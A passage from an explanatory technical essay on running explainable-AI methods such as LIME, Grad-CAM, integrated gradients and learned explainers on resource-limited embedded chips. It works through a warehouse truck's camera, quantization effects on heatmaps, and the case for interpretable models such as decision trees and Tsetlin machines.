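E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c

To see why, suppose Anna wants to send Ben the right output, and Ben already has the input. She can send him the explanation, which lets him calculate the AI's probabilities, followed by a code that picks out the right output. The better the AI, the shorter this code can be. It takes about one bit if the AI gave the right output a probability of 1/2, and about ten bits if it gave 1/1,024. The remaining logarithm covers the bits that tell Ben where the explanation ends. Anna's message is one way of describing the output, so apart from a constant it can't be shorter than the shortest description.

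If the shortest description takes 1,000 bits and the AI is good enough that the code takes only 100, the explanation and its end marker need about 900 bits, ignoring the constant. At seven bits per character, the explanation has at least 126 characters. A more complex environment raises this minimum, until the explanation is too long for anyone to read.

The inequality hardly restricts anything for a single picture from the truck. The right output is "person" or "no person", and a very short program can print either, so the right-hand side stays tiny. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, the network's score of 0.87 is already a completely faithful explanation of its answer to that picture, because it states the output probabilities exactly, but the driver can't learn from it why the truck braked. The limit could matter for an explanation that has to reproduce the network's answers to many thousands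 of pictures, or its internal values, which Suzuki and Wang allow as part of the output.

The theorem also doesn't limit computation. It concerns the length of an explanation in characters, not the time a chip needs to produce it, which Suzuki and Wang leave for future work. Its only link to the truck's resources is indirect, since a longer explanation takes more memory to store. Suzuki and Wang cite an earlier result by Bressan and colleagues that comes somewhat closer to a computing limit. It relates the height of a decision tree, which determines how many comparisons a chip may have to make, to how well the tree can approximate another model.

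Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. The proof rules out a short and exact account of everything a complex network does. It doesn't cover explanations that are only mostly faithful, so how little computation a chip would need to produce a good partial explanation remains an open question. Engineers also can't work out the limit for their own product, because nobody has a practical way to calculate C for a complex environment.

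### When is research worth trying?

Three questions help to separate a research problem from an ordinary trade-off. Is the requirement fixed? Has anyone proved a lower bound on the resources any method needs to meet it? And how far above that bound are the best current methods?

The bound is the least familiar of these to most engineers, but they can sometimes work one out. Suppose an explanation method may use only the network's inputs and outputs, as LIME does, and has to find how much each of 196 patches contributes to the score. Even in the simplest case, where each patch adds a fixed amount, there are 197 unknown numbers: one for each patch and one for the score with every patch hidden. Each forward pass supplies one equation. Without further assumptions, the method therefore needs at least 197 passes:

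197 × 45 ms ≈ 8.9 s

LIME with 1,000 copies takes 45 seconds, about five times as long. Better sampling could close some of that gap but could never bring this kind of explanation down to 15 ms. To meet the truck's limit, researchers would have to use fewer patches, assume that only a few of them matter, or look inside the network.

A bound on memory may no longer hold when its assumptions change. Before Pex, the largest layer's input and output seemed to set the minimum memory for a network, but that was true only for software that finished each layer before starting the next. Pex's schedules are also the best available only if the chip may not compute anything twice. A method that processes the image in patches allows some repeated computation. It needed 321 kB for MobileNet-v2, compared with 376 kB for partial execution alone, but required 9.3% more multiplications.

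The comparison should also start from the best available method. Singh and Roy apply their figure of over 1,000 passes to Grad-CAM as well, even though Grad-CAM needs far fewer. Measuring the gap from their figure would make the research problem look far larger than it is.

| What the engineers find | What to do |
|---|---|
| The requirement can be relaxed | Use trade-off analysis |
| It is fixed, and the lower bound exceeds the budget | Change the hardware or the assumptions behind the bound |
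| It is fixed, the bound is well below the budget, and present methods are above the budget | Do research |
| It is fixed, and nobody knows a bound | Find out where present methods spend their time and memory before committing to a large project |

The made-up choice between methods A, B and C belongs in the last row if the buyer really needs an explanation in every cycle. Method B is faithful enough but takes 30 ms, twice the available time. Nobody has proved that a network without CAM's special final layer needs that long to produce an explanation of the same quality. CAM is fast on networks that have this layer, so useful heatmaps are not always slow. The engineers should measure which steps take up B's 30 ms. If most of the time is spent repeating calculations from the forward pass, this is the same kind of waste that Liberis and Lane found in memory use.

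## Can existing explanation methods be made to fit on the device?

Most of Grad-CAM's running time can be avoided. Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) report that its overhead in ordinary software was more than 2 times the running time of the forward pass. For a small version of the network ResNet18, they cut this to less than 0.01 times by computing the gradients in advance and building the calculation into an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip with circuits that engineers can rearrange after manufacture.

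Other researchers have saved resources by using fewer samples, training a second network to predict the explanation, or designing special chips. Most of these methods reduce fidelity or generality, or require extra chip area or training.

### Working out the gradients before deployment

Machine-learning software normally derives the gradients while the network runs, from a record of every operation in the forward pass. This suits researchers, who change their networks often. The truck's network stays the same between updates, so a compiler can derive the gradient formulas once, and the chip only has to do the arithmetic.

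For ResNet18, very little arithmetic remains. The standard version averages each of its last 512 feature maps and feeds the averages into a single layer of weights. With 49 values per map, the score is:

y = b + Σ wₘ × (sum of the values in Aₘ) / 49

The gradient of y with respect to any value in map Aₘ is wₘ/49 for every image. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore constants that engineers can store before the device ships. Weighting and adding up the maps takes 512 × 49 = 25,088 multiplications, while the standard network's forward pass takes about 1.8 billion. An overhead below 0.01 is therefore plausible, even for a smaller version of the network.

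The result is less general than it looks, though. On a network that ends this way, Grad-CAM gives the same heatmap as CAM apart from the scale, and CAM doesn't need a backward pass.

Fitting an explanation method on the chip is harder when CAM can't handle the network. Suppose the truck's new network feeds 576 averages into a layer of 1,024 values, applies a nonlinear function, and then computes the score. The gradient now depends on the picture, but the chip can compute it with 1,024 × 576 = 589,824 multiplications. That is about 1% of the forward pass of a network like MobileNetV3-Small, or about half a millisecond on the truck. Even code that ran ten times less efficiently than the forward pass would fit into the spare 15 ms. Nobody has measured this on the truck's kind of chip, but the estimate suggests that the chip is fast enough for such a network and only the software is missing.

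The two overhead figures don't show how much of the gain came from the compiler, because the first is for general software on processors and graphics cards and the second is for a circuit designed for one task. Running the precomputed formulas on the same processor as the old software would have separated the compiler's effect from the hardware's. The abstract gives neither times in milliseconds nor a fidelity score. Fidelity should hardly suffer, because the formulas produce the same gradients as before, apart from rounding. The drawbacks are that a new network needs a new design and that the manufacturer has to put an FPGA in the truck.

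The choice of baseline matters even more for *A Lightweight Explainability Framework for Neural Networks*, a preprint about an optimised Grad-CAM for phones and Raspberry Pi boards. It reports that this version runs more than 300 times faster than "naive implementations", with robust fidelity. But Grad-CAM needs less than one full backward pass, so a version 300 times slower must have spent nearly all its running time on unnecessary work.

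### Storing one bit instead of a number

A pixel-level heatmap needs a full backward pass, which normally requires storing the values from every layer. Bhat, Assoa and Raychowdhury (2022), in *Gradient Backpropagation based Feature Attribution to Enable Explainable-AI on the Edge*, found that most of those values are unnecessary. ReLU, the common function that sets negative values to zero, has a slope of either 0 or 1, so one bit per value is enough. A pooling layer that keeps the largest of four neighbouring values needs two bits to record which one it kept.

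The test used a network with about 591,000 parameters and images of 32 by 32 pixels. Standard software would have stored 3.4 megabits (about 425 kB), 137 times as much as the 24.7 kilobits (about 3 kB) the design stored.

That factor depends on an unusual network. The 24.7 kilobits consist of 24,576 bits for two pooling layers and 128 bits for a single ReLU layer near the end. The network as listed has no ReLU after any of its four convolutional layers, though most image networks do. Adding those ReLUs would take another 98,304 bits and reduce the saving to a factor of about 28, but the total would still be only 15 kB, so the idea would still work. It would not transfer directly to MobileNetV3-Small, whose first layer uses a smoother function with many possible slopes, so engineers who want the saving have to choose a network with simpler functions.

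The backward pass can also reuse the circuits of the forward pass. The gradient of a convolution is another convolution, with the filters rotated by 180 degrees and the inputs and outputs swapped, so the design loads the same weights in a different order. The extra steps still need control logic. On the smallest of three FPGA boards, adding the explanation raised logic use from 72% to 99% and the simulated time per picture from 43.5 ms to 66.8 ms. Bhat and colleagues didn't measure the fidelity of the heatmaps.

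More complicated gradients need more of the chip's resources. *INR-Arch* (2023) is a compiler that turns gradient calculations into FPGA designs, though for a purpose other than explanation. Its design for computing gradients of gradients had to do fewer multiplications in parallel to fit on a data-centre FPGA.

### Using fewer or better-placed samples

Integrated gradients fades in the picture from black and averages the gradients at steps along the way. Evenly spaced steps waste much of this computation. In an example from *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, the network's probability for its answer was 0.83 when the picture was a quarter faded in and 0.89 at full strength, so most of the gradient falls in the first quarter of the path.

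The improved method divides the path into a few equal intervals, runs the network at each boundary, and records how much the probability changes across each interval. It then gives each interval steps in proportion to the square root of that change. If the probability rises by 0.64 in the first of four intervals and by 0.04 in each of the others, the square roots are 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Out of 70 steps, the first interval gets 40 and the others get 10 each. If the steps were proportional to the change itself, the later intervals would get fewer than four each, which is too few for an accurate average.

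The scores of all pixels should add up to the difference between the network's output for the real picture and its output for the black one. The researchers checked how closely this sum matched the difference to decide how many steps were enough. At a tolerance of 0.02, the new placement was 2.6 times as fast as even spacing, and at 0.005 it was 3.6 times as fast. The extra forward passes took at most 3.2% of the total time.

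This saving takes little effort because it requires no training or new hardware. But it was measured on a graphics card, and the test only shows that the heatmap's scores add up to the right total, which can happen even when the wrong pixels have high scores.

On the truck, 50 evenly spaced steps take 4.5 seconds of processor time. If the 3.6-fold saving held for so few steps, 14 steps and five extra forward passes would take about 1.5 seconds. With 15 ms to spare in each cycle, the explanation would be ready after ten seconds, which is soon enough for the maintenance engineer but not for the driver. The truck would also still lack the memory for a full backward pass.

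Methods that use only forward passes can save more by scoring fewer parts of the picture. With 16 large patches instead of 196 small ones, the minimum falls from 197 passes to 17, or about 0.8 seconds on the truck. The explanation is less detailed, because a large patch might contain both a hanging strap and a person's arm.

Sometimes the user doesn't need a detailed explanation. An engineer looking for a faulty valve, for example, wants one score per valve. *ShaTS*, the Shapley method for industrial plants, can provide this by treating all the readings from one sensor or actuator as a single unit from the start. Ordinary Kernel SHAP, which scored the readings separately and grouped the scores afterwards, failed to meet the real-time requirement more often.

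When a model has only a few inputs, a device can explain its output by changing them one at a time. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) used this method on a model that looks for malicious circuits hidden in chip designs. The method increases each of the model's five inputs by 0.01, runs the model again, and records the change in output. An explanation took 0.16 ms, compared with 1.10 ms for SHAP.

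This sevenfold saving may have reduced fidelity. The model consists of decision trees, whose output changes only when an input crosses a threshold. An input of 3.2 compared against a threshold of 3.5 would get a score of zero, even if the decision depended on it.

### Explanations within a mobile network's time limit

Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAI-on-RAN*, tested explanations on a 5G mobile network, where control loops typically take 10 to 100 ms, a deadline similar to the truck's. A small neural network used five measurements, including recent speed and signal quality, to predict the download speed of a phone on a remote-controlled robot.

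They compared three explanations. The first uses the network's attention weights, which the network already computes to set how much each of the last five moments counts. The second combines attention with integrated gradients, reduced to five steps. The third is SHAP, reduced to 16 samples.

| Explanation | Added time | Total time per prediction | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3 ms | – |
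| Attention | 0.6 ms | 5.9 ms | 0.45 |
| Attention and integrated gradients | 2.8 ms | 8.1 ms | 0.62 |
| SHAP | about 15 ms | about 20.4 ms | 0.33 |

The last column shows the average of the scores that the paper plots for the five measurements. Each score measures how well the explanation, treated as a simple weighted sum, predicts the network's output for similar inputs. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

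Basaran and Dressler describe attention as the least faithful of the three methods, but SHAP ranks last in their results. In their direct comparison, too, the combined method beat SHAP by a median of 0.41 and attention by only 0.17. However, SHAP was at a disadvantage because it had so few samples that its scores varied between runs, and because a test based on weighted sums favours integrated gradients, which averages slopes. The 15 ms is an estimate, since they timed SHAP separately rather than in the live system.

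Attention needed few extra resources because the explanation was already part of the network. However, it works only for networks with an attention layer, and here it showed which moment mattered but not which measurement.

These times don't apply to a microcontroller. The whole system ran on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor that can do thousands of calculations at once. Five steps of integrated gradients therefore took only about half as long as one forward pass. The truck's processor would have to run five forward and five backward passes one after another, taking ten times as long as one forward pass.

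### Training a second network to predict the explanation

Engineers can also do the sampling in advance by training a second, smaller network, called a learned explainer, to produce the attributions in one forward pass. FastSHAP, a widely used design, predicts Shapley values.

*Fast-DataShapley* (2025) sets out the training rule. The program takes a training picture, hides a random selection of patches, and runs the main network on the rest. The explainer must assign the patches scores φ such that the scores of the visible patches S add up to the rise in output compared with a fully hidden picture. Training minimises the average squared error:

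[ f(S) − f(∅) − Σ φᵢ ]², with the sum over the patches i in S

In the earlier example with two patches, showing only the strap raised the score by 0.6, showing only the reflection raised it by 0.2, and showing both raised it by 0.7. No pair of patch scores fits all three results, because 0.6 and 0.2 add up to 0.8. If the patch scores must add up to 0.7, taking 0.05 off each gives the smallest squared error. The results, 0.55 and 0.15, are the exact Shapley values. The explainer can learn these values without anyone having calculated them for the training pictures.

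A learned explainer would suit the truck because it needs only forward passes and takes the same time for every picture. An explainer that needs about a quarter of the main network's computation would take roughly 11 ms and fit into one cycle, but its weights would also have to fit into the 548 kB of free Flash.

FastSHAP moves computation to training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to train it for a language model. The language model and the explainer both had to be in the graphics processor's memory, which left room for only one text and 32 altered copies of it at a time. Training was unstable, and the final run took three days on an A100. With so few copies, the explainer was in effect learning to imitate a 32-sample version of Kernel SHAP, which the same paper had found unreliable. A small image network would need less memory, but the explainer still couldn't be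 better than the samples it learns from.

Fidelity can suffer too. *GRAIL* (2026) trained an explainer for time series such as heart recordings. The explainer did well in tests that altered the signals in unrealistic ways, but was only competitive when the signals were realistic. Its explanations were more stable than those from the exact calculation when the signal shifted in time.

The truck's stop at 14:07 needs an explanation because something unusual happened, but a trained explainer is least reliable on pictures unlike those in its training set. LIME at least runs the main network again on altered versions of the actual picture. The engineers would also have to retrain and retest the explainer after every update of the main network, or it would keep explaining the old version.

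### Building a chip for explanations

*A 26.55TOPS/W Explainable AI Processor with Dynamic Workload Allocation* (2023), from the Korean university KAIST, presents a chip that is designed for explanations and also compresses and prunes heatmaps. The figure in the title means 26.55 trillion operations per second per watt.

A forward pass of MobileNetV3-Small takes about 120 million operations, counting each multiplication and addition separately. At the chip's stated efficiency, that would use 4.5 microjoules, about 3,000 times less than the 0.0135 joules estimated for a pass on the truck's microcontroller. This could extend the battery life of the sensor that runs on an AA cell from hours to years. But stated efficiencies are usually best cases, and fetching data from memory can use much more energy than the arithmetic. Operations per watt also don't measure the quality of the heatmaps.

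Explanation methods are harder to change on a special-purpose chip than in software, and the manufacturer has to buy the chip, find space for it and include it in the safety assessment. An FPGA is more flexible than such a chip but usually costs more than a microcontroller. Either may make sense in a car or a medical scanner but is unlikely in a $3 sensor board.

There are still few results from microcontrollers. Dehghani and colleagues review several systems that generate explanations on small devices, but note that such studies often give little information about the computing resources required. CAM, the method they selected with their framework, still comes closest to a solution for the truck.

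By their estimate, a black-and-white heatmap takes as much memory on the chip as the full one, and it took slightly longer to compute. It would help only when sending the heatmap over a slow data link, because the 49 cells would take 49 bits instead of 49 bytes.

### What low-precision numbers do to a heatmap

Compressing a network to 8-bit numbers often leaves its accuracy almost unchanged, so engineers may assume that the explanations stay the same too.

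In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) tested this assumption on five image networks. They trained each to tell pizza from steak and bicycles from motorbikes, then rounded its weights to 8 or 4 bits. They computed Grad-CAM and LIME heatmaps before and after rounding, and measured how strongly the heatmaps from before correlated with those from after. A value of 1 means the same pattern, and 0 means no relationship.

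| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | LIME, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.11 |

The networks' accuracy fell only slightly, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the changes, which were largest for EfficientNet-B0. At 8 bits, the top fifth of its LIME heatmap had an overlap of 0.14 with the original top fifth (shared area divided by combined area). Two randomly chosen fifths of a picture would have an overlap of about 0.11.

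Rabbi and colleagues recommend DenseNet161 where explanations are critical, but its more than 25 million parameters are too many for the truck's 2 MB of Flash. The LIME heatmaps changed most for MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, the two networks in the table best suited to small devices.

A heatmap can change without getting worse. In tests that removed and restored the highest-scoring regions, the heatmaps did about as well at low precision as at full precision. For EfficientNet-B0 with Grad-CAM, the gap between the restoring and removing scores, which is larger for better heatmaps, rose from 0.24 to 0.31 at 8 bits. The heatmaps seem to change because the compressed network relies on somewhat different parts of the picture.

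This makes it risky to compute explanations on the original network, as Iftikhar and colleagues did for their attack detector. The maintenance engineer should get a heatmap of the 8-bit version, even if a workstation computes it.

An accident investigator would be most interested in the cases where compression changed the network's answer. In those cases, the Grad-CAM heatmaps from before and after compression were negatively correlated on average, as if the network had started focusing on different parts of the image. This may be partly because the task has only two possible answers. Evidence for steak is often evidence against pizza, so heatmaps explaining different answers would differ even if the network had barely changed.

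The study is also limited because it rounded only the weights, as Iftikhar and colleagues did, and used two simple tasks. Language models, which are larger networks of a different kind, show no uniform pattern either. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counted the neurons that contributed strongly to a model's answers and found that compression raised the number in some models and lowered it in others.

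Engineers can take attributions into account when they choose the precision. *Generalizable Mixed-Precision Quantization via Attribution Rank Preservation* (2021) gives different parts of a network different numbers of bits, and searches for a combination that keeps the image regions in the same order of importance. Requiring identical scores failed because a compressed network has less capacity and must concentrate on fewer regions. The method was designed to preserve accuracy on new images. The search adds to the development work, but it runs before deployment, so it uses none of the truck's 15 ms.

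## Can a model that is readable by design avoid the cost?

For many sensor tasks, it can. Suppose the truck's manufacturer wants a built-in monitor to report faults in the brake hydraulics. A small decision tree could do this with three comparisons and 29 bytes of stored data, and the comparisons also serve as the explanation.

### A fault found in three comparisons

The truck brakes, and its sensors read a pressure of 42 bar, a pump current of 3.1 A and a fluid level of 15%. A tree with made-up thresholds reaches its diagnosis like this:

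1. Is the pressure below 60 bar? Yes.
2. Is the pump current below 4 A? Yes.
3. Is the fluid level below 20%? Yes, so the output is "leak".

Other answers lead to other diagnoses, such as "worn pump". A full three-level tree stores 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 comparisons and 8 possible outputs, but each run uses only three of the comparisons. *Adaptive Random Forests for Energy-Efficient Inference on Microcontrollers* (2022) sets out the general rule that running time grows with the number of levels, while the memory for a full tree roughly doubles with each added level.

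If a comparison takes one byte for the sensor's number and two for the threshold, and an output takes one byte, the tree needs:

7 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 29 bytes

The model makes three comparisons each time it runs, so its worst-case execution time is easy to bound. Even at 30 clock cycles per comparison, a 200 MHz processor finishes in under half a microsecond.

The program keeps the explanation by storing the output and the three readings, which take seven bytes in total. The truck's free Flash has room for only three camera pictures, but it can hold about 80,000 of these records, enough for more than two hours at one record per cycle.

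Repeating the comparisons with the stored readings gives "leak" again, so the explanation has perfect fidelity. But the path shows how the model reached its diagnosis, not the actual condition of the brake. If the level sensor is stuck at 15%, the explanation is just as exact even though the diagnosis is wrong.

Some faults show up only in the relation between two sensors. For example, a pump's flow may be normal for a low speed but far too low for a high one. A tree that tests one sensor at a time needs many thresholds to capture this. *Discovery of fully efficient fault indicators along a data-based diagnosis process* (2026) presents a method that instead learns a formula for each branching point, and looks for formulas whose value is ideally zero when nothing is wrong. An engineer can still read the result, and the tree stays small.

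### Rule lists and Tsetlin machines

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a program checks in order. The first rule that matches determines the output, and the explanation is that rule plus the fact that no earlier rule matched.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a three-rule model that predicts whether a released person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A program learned the rules from data in under a minute. On data from one Florida county, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system that uses more than 130 factors. The extra factors therefore added little accuracy, though this does not show that either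 system is accurate enough for its purpose.

A Tsetlin machine uses many short rules at once. It first turns the readings into yes-or-no conditions, such as "pressure below 60 bar". Each learned rule, called a clause, joins some of these conditions with "and" and fires when all of them are true. Half of the clauses count as votes for a class when they fire, and the other half count as votes against it. If three clauses for "leak" and one against it fire, the total is +2. With several possible faults, the machine picks the class with the highest total.

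During training, a small counter for each condition in each clause determines whether the clause includes that condition. When a clause fires correctly, training tends to move the counters of the true conditions towards inclusion. When a clause fires wrongly, training moves the counters of conditions that are false towards inclusion, because adding one of them would have stopped the clause from firing.

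The explanation is the list of clauses that fired. The machine has already computed them, so the only extra work is to store one bit per clause. How readable the list is depends on its length.

### Measurements on microcontrollers

In *ETHEREAL*, a paper presented at the tinyML Research Symposium, Duan, Shafik and Yakovlev (2025) described a way to shorten the clauses. If a condition appears in clauses both for and against the same class, it is probably of little use in identifying that class, so the training procedure removes it and lets later training restore it if needed. On a Cortex-M7 board, they compared the resulting model with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and a binarised neural network, whose weights can take only two values. Two of their eight tasks show how much the results vary. One classifies breast masses as benign or malignant from five recorded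 features, and the other distinguishes 11 conditions of an electric drive.

| Task and model | Accuracy | Time | Memory | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses, forest | 83.9% | 14 ms | 114 kB | 3.3 mJ |
| Breast masses, binarised network | 82.4% | 160 ms | 44 kB | 37.6 mJ |
| Breast masses, shortened Tsetlin machine | 83.9% | 8 ms | 17 kB | 2.8 mJ |
| Electric drive, forest | 88.9% | 31 ms | 1,928 kB | 7.8 mJ |
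| Electric drive, binarised network | 56.8% | 1,410 ms | 2,203 kB | 353.8 mJ |
| Electric drive, shortened Tsetlin machine | 85.1% | 910 ms | 1,214 kB | 238.4 mJ |

The Tsetlin machine is as accurate as the forest for the breast masses and better on every other measure, but for the drive it takes 29 times as long as the forest and needs more memory than the truck's free SRAM and Flash combined.

The larger machine is also hard to read. It has 300 clauses for each of 11 classes and an average of 8.6 conditions per clause. That makes about 28,000 conditions, or 2,600 per class, compared with about 84 per class in the breast-mass machine. The forest for the drive is no easier to read, since each answer combines the paths through 30 trees of up to 16 levels. *Boosted Trees on a Diet* (2025) reports that large groups of trees can be compressed by a factor of 4 to 16 at comparable quality, which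 helps them fit on a chip, but an engineer would still have many trees to read.

The binarised network is a weak baseline. A version with twice as many neurons reached 72.9% on the drive task, and a small 8-bit network might do better still. Duan and colleagues also ran everything in MicroPython, which is much slower than compiled code, so the times are useful only for comparing the models with one another.

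In *Two-stage Human Activity Recognition on Microcontrollers with Decision Trees and CNNs*, Daghero, Jahier Pagliari and Poncino (2022) used compiled code and a stronger network to recognise 12 activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs, from a phone's motion sensors. The most accurate neural network reached 84% accuracy, using 37.8 kB of memory, and each answer took 6.9 ms and 26.2 microjoules. No single tree or forest they tried exceeded 71%, even when it used more memory than their best system.

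The best system combined a decision tree with a neural network. The 0.2 kB tree, which used 341 times less energy than the smallest network tested, recognised sitting and lying down and passed everything else to the network. Accuracy rose to 87% and average energy use fell by about a third. But sitting and lying down made up only about 30% of the samples, so most answers still came from the network. If the device confuses walking with climbing stairs, the user has no readable path that explains why, and people are most likely to ask about difficult cases like this.

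These energy figures can't be compared with Duan and colleagues', which are in millijoules and come from a different chip, program and task. *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (2026) found the same problem across 25 studies. Twelve measured energy directly on the device, while others estimated it from running times or simulations, and the studies used different units.

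A Tsetlin machine's speed also depends on how engineers train it. *Inference Latency-Aware Tsetlin Machine Training* (2026) examined two training settings and found that accuracy and running time were largely independent, so engineers can often make the machine faster with little loss of accuracy, for example by raising the setting *s*. But according to Duan and colleagues, a higher *s* makes clauses more likely to include a condition, so the faster machine may be harder to read.

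### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated to understand or that a company keeps secret. She says a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then be the same as that model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. Engineers looking for a fault must also check two models instead of one.

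She also disputes that accuracy has to suffer, and draws on her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But when her team could read a model, they found errors in the data and in their own assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions much more. The same could happen with the truck's hydraulics. If a tree predicts leaks from the day of the week, an engineer will notice and look for the cause.

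Rudin suggests that companies should at least have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The truck's buyer could require this in the contract. The comparison would take the supplier a few days and would show how much accuracy the neural network adds.

### Why many good models should include a simple one

Rudin also gives a general reason why accurate and readable models should often exist. The *Rashomon set* contains all the models whose error is close to the lowest achievable. The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that very different models often predict equally well. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

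Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed the mathematics in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). They measure the set by the Rashomon ratio, the share of all models under consideration that are nearly as accurate as the best. If 20,000 of a million possible trees come within one percentage point of the best, the ratio is 2%. If a complicated model is accurate, and so is every model that behaves almost like it, a large enough group of these models will include a simpler one. The proof holds only "under suitable assumptions", including that simple models can approximate the complicated ones well.

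*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) attributes the large set of about equally good models to chance in the outcomes. Of two pumps with identical readings, one may fail because of a hidden crack. A complicated model partly fits such accidents and so does worse on new pumps. The analyst notices this in testing and switches to simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well.

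Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, expects no trade-off for most tabular datasets with noisy outcomes. But the Rashomon set may be smaller for problems with little noise. Her example is computer vision, where the correct label for a picture of a chair is always "chair", and she accepts that complex neural networks dominate there.

### Do the objections hold?

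In reply to the 2018 version of the argument, Crook and colleagues point out that Rudin hadn't shown that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain simple models in every domain. The work on noise partly addresses this objection by identifying a condition under which simple models are likely. It doesn't show that they exist in every domain, but Rudin no longer claims that they do.

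They also object that a tree stops being readable when it grows large. A full ten-level tree of the kind used for the hydraulics has 1,023 comparisons and takes about 4 kB, so memory isn't the problem. The maintenance engineer could still follow the ten comparisons behind one diagnosis. Rudin similarly notes that a large logical model can give small explanations. But the objection is much stronger for a certifier who wants to know how the whole tree behaves, because they would have to go through all 1,023 comparisons.

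Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Crook and colleagues conclude that a simple model may exist that nobody can find in a reasonable time. This seems less serious in practice, because Rudin reports that current programs find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Still, in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train. The longer training is worthwhile for an embedded system, because it happens before deployment.

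Crook and colleagues have a stronger argument when they ask for equal development time on both sides of the comparison. They also think Rudin underestimates post-hoc methods. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether such methods' heatmaps reflect what the network computes, and Grad-CAM passed while another method failed.

### Evidence since 2025

Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly find small differences in accuracy between interpretable models and black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the most accurate black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) The paper concludes that interpretability reduced accuracy somewhat and that a black box with explanations did well. Whether a difference of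 0.017 matters depends on the task, since it could lead to injuries in a braking system but would have little effect in a reminder to top up the fluid.

*XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beat older interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested. The network matched black-box models on some datasets but fell behind the best of them on at least one. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which interpretable models were only slightly less accurate. It also covers a public policy study that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but found that interpretable models were not automatically more explainable. An engineer should therefore check that the driver or mechanic understands a path through a decision tree, rather than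 assume so because the tree is small.

Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking of interpretable methods for classification, so a team has to try several on its own data. They compared these methods only with one another, so the study doesn't show how a neural network would have done on the same 216 datasets.

Explainability and limited resources do not conflict when a compact model is accurate enough using a few meaningful measurements. Likely examples are diagnosing a pump, detecting overheating and deciding when a bearing needs service. The review *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that simple thresholds remain useful in safety-critical applications where predictable timing and readability matter more than sophisticated detection.

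For some of these tasks, a neural network would also be small enough to explain on the chip. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) tested controllers that use at most 7.5 kB of Flash and 3.67 microjoules per run on a microcontroller. A LIME explanation that takes a thousand runs would use less than 4 millijoules, compared with 13.5 joules for the truck's image network. A tree's remaining advantage is that its explanation is exact.

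### Why the truck's camera is harder

The truck's camera picture contains about 150,000 colour values. A ten-level decision tree would test at most ten of them, and if the person moved a step to the left, those ten would show the floor. The path through the tree would also be useless as an explanation, because "pixel 31,204 is brighter than 97" would mean nothing to the driver.

For the hydraulics, engineers had already chosen meaningful inputs such as pressure and fluid level. Crook and colleagues argue that this is hard to do for images, because people easily recognise a person but can't write pixel-level rules for doing so. Image features designed by hand over decades gave worse results than networks that learn their own.

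Simple pictures are an exception. *The Tsetlin Machine* (2018) reports 98.2% accuracy on handwritten digits converted to black and white. But each picture shows one digit at about the same size and in the same place, while a person in a warehouse may be crouching in poor light, half hidden behind a rack.

For images, Rudin proposes keeping the neural network and adding a layer of prototypes, which are parts of training pictures. For the truck, these might be a typical head, leg or shoulder. The network compares regions of the new picture with each prototype and adds up the similarities to get a score, so the comparisons are part of the computation rather than a later guess at it. She reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the original networks, though harder to train.

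The extra computation would be small. Ten prototypes, each compared with all 49 regions of a final layer with 576 maps, need:

10 × 49 × 576 = 282,240 multiplications

That is about 0.5% of the forward pass of MobileNetV3-Small, or roughly 0.2 ms on the truck. Storing the prototypes and a small picture of each would take less than 40 kB of Flash. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that resources aren't the main obstacle.

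The explanation would still be only partly readable. If the network mistakes a hanging strap for a leg, the maintenance engineer can see which prototype the strap matched, but not why the network rated the two as similar, because it measures similarity with values it learned itself.

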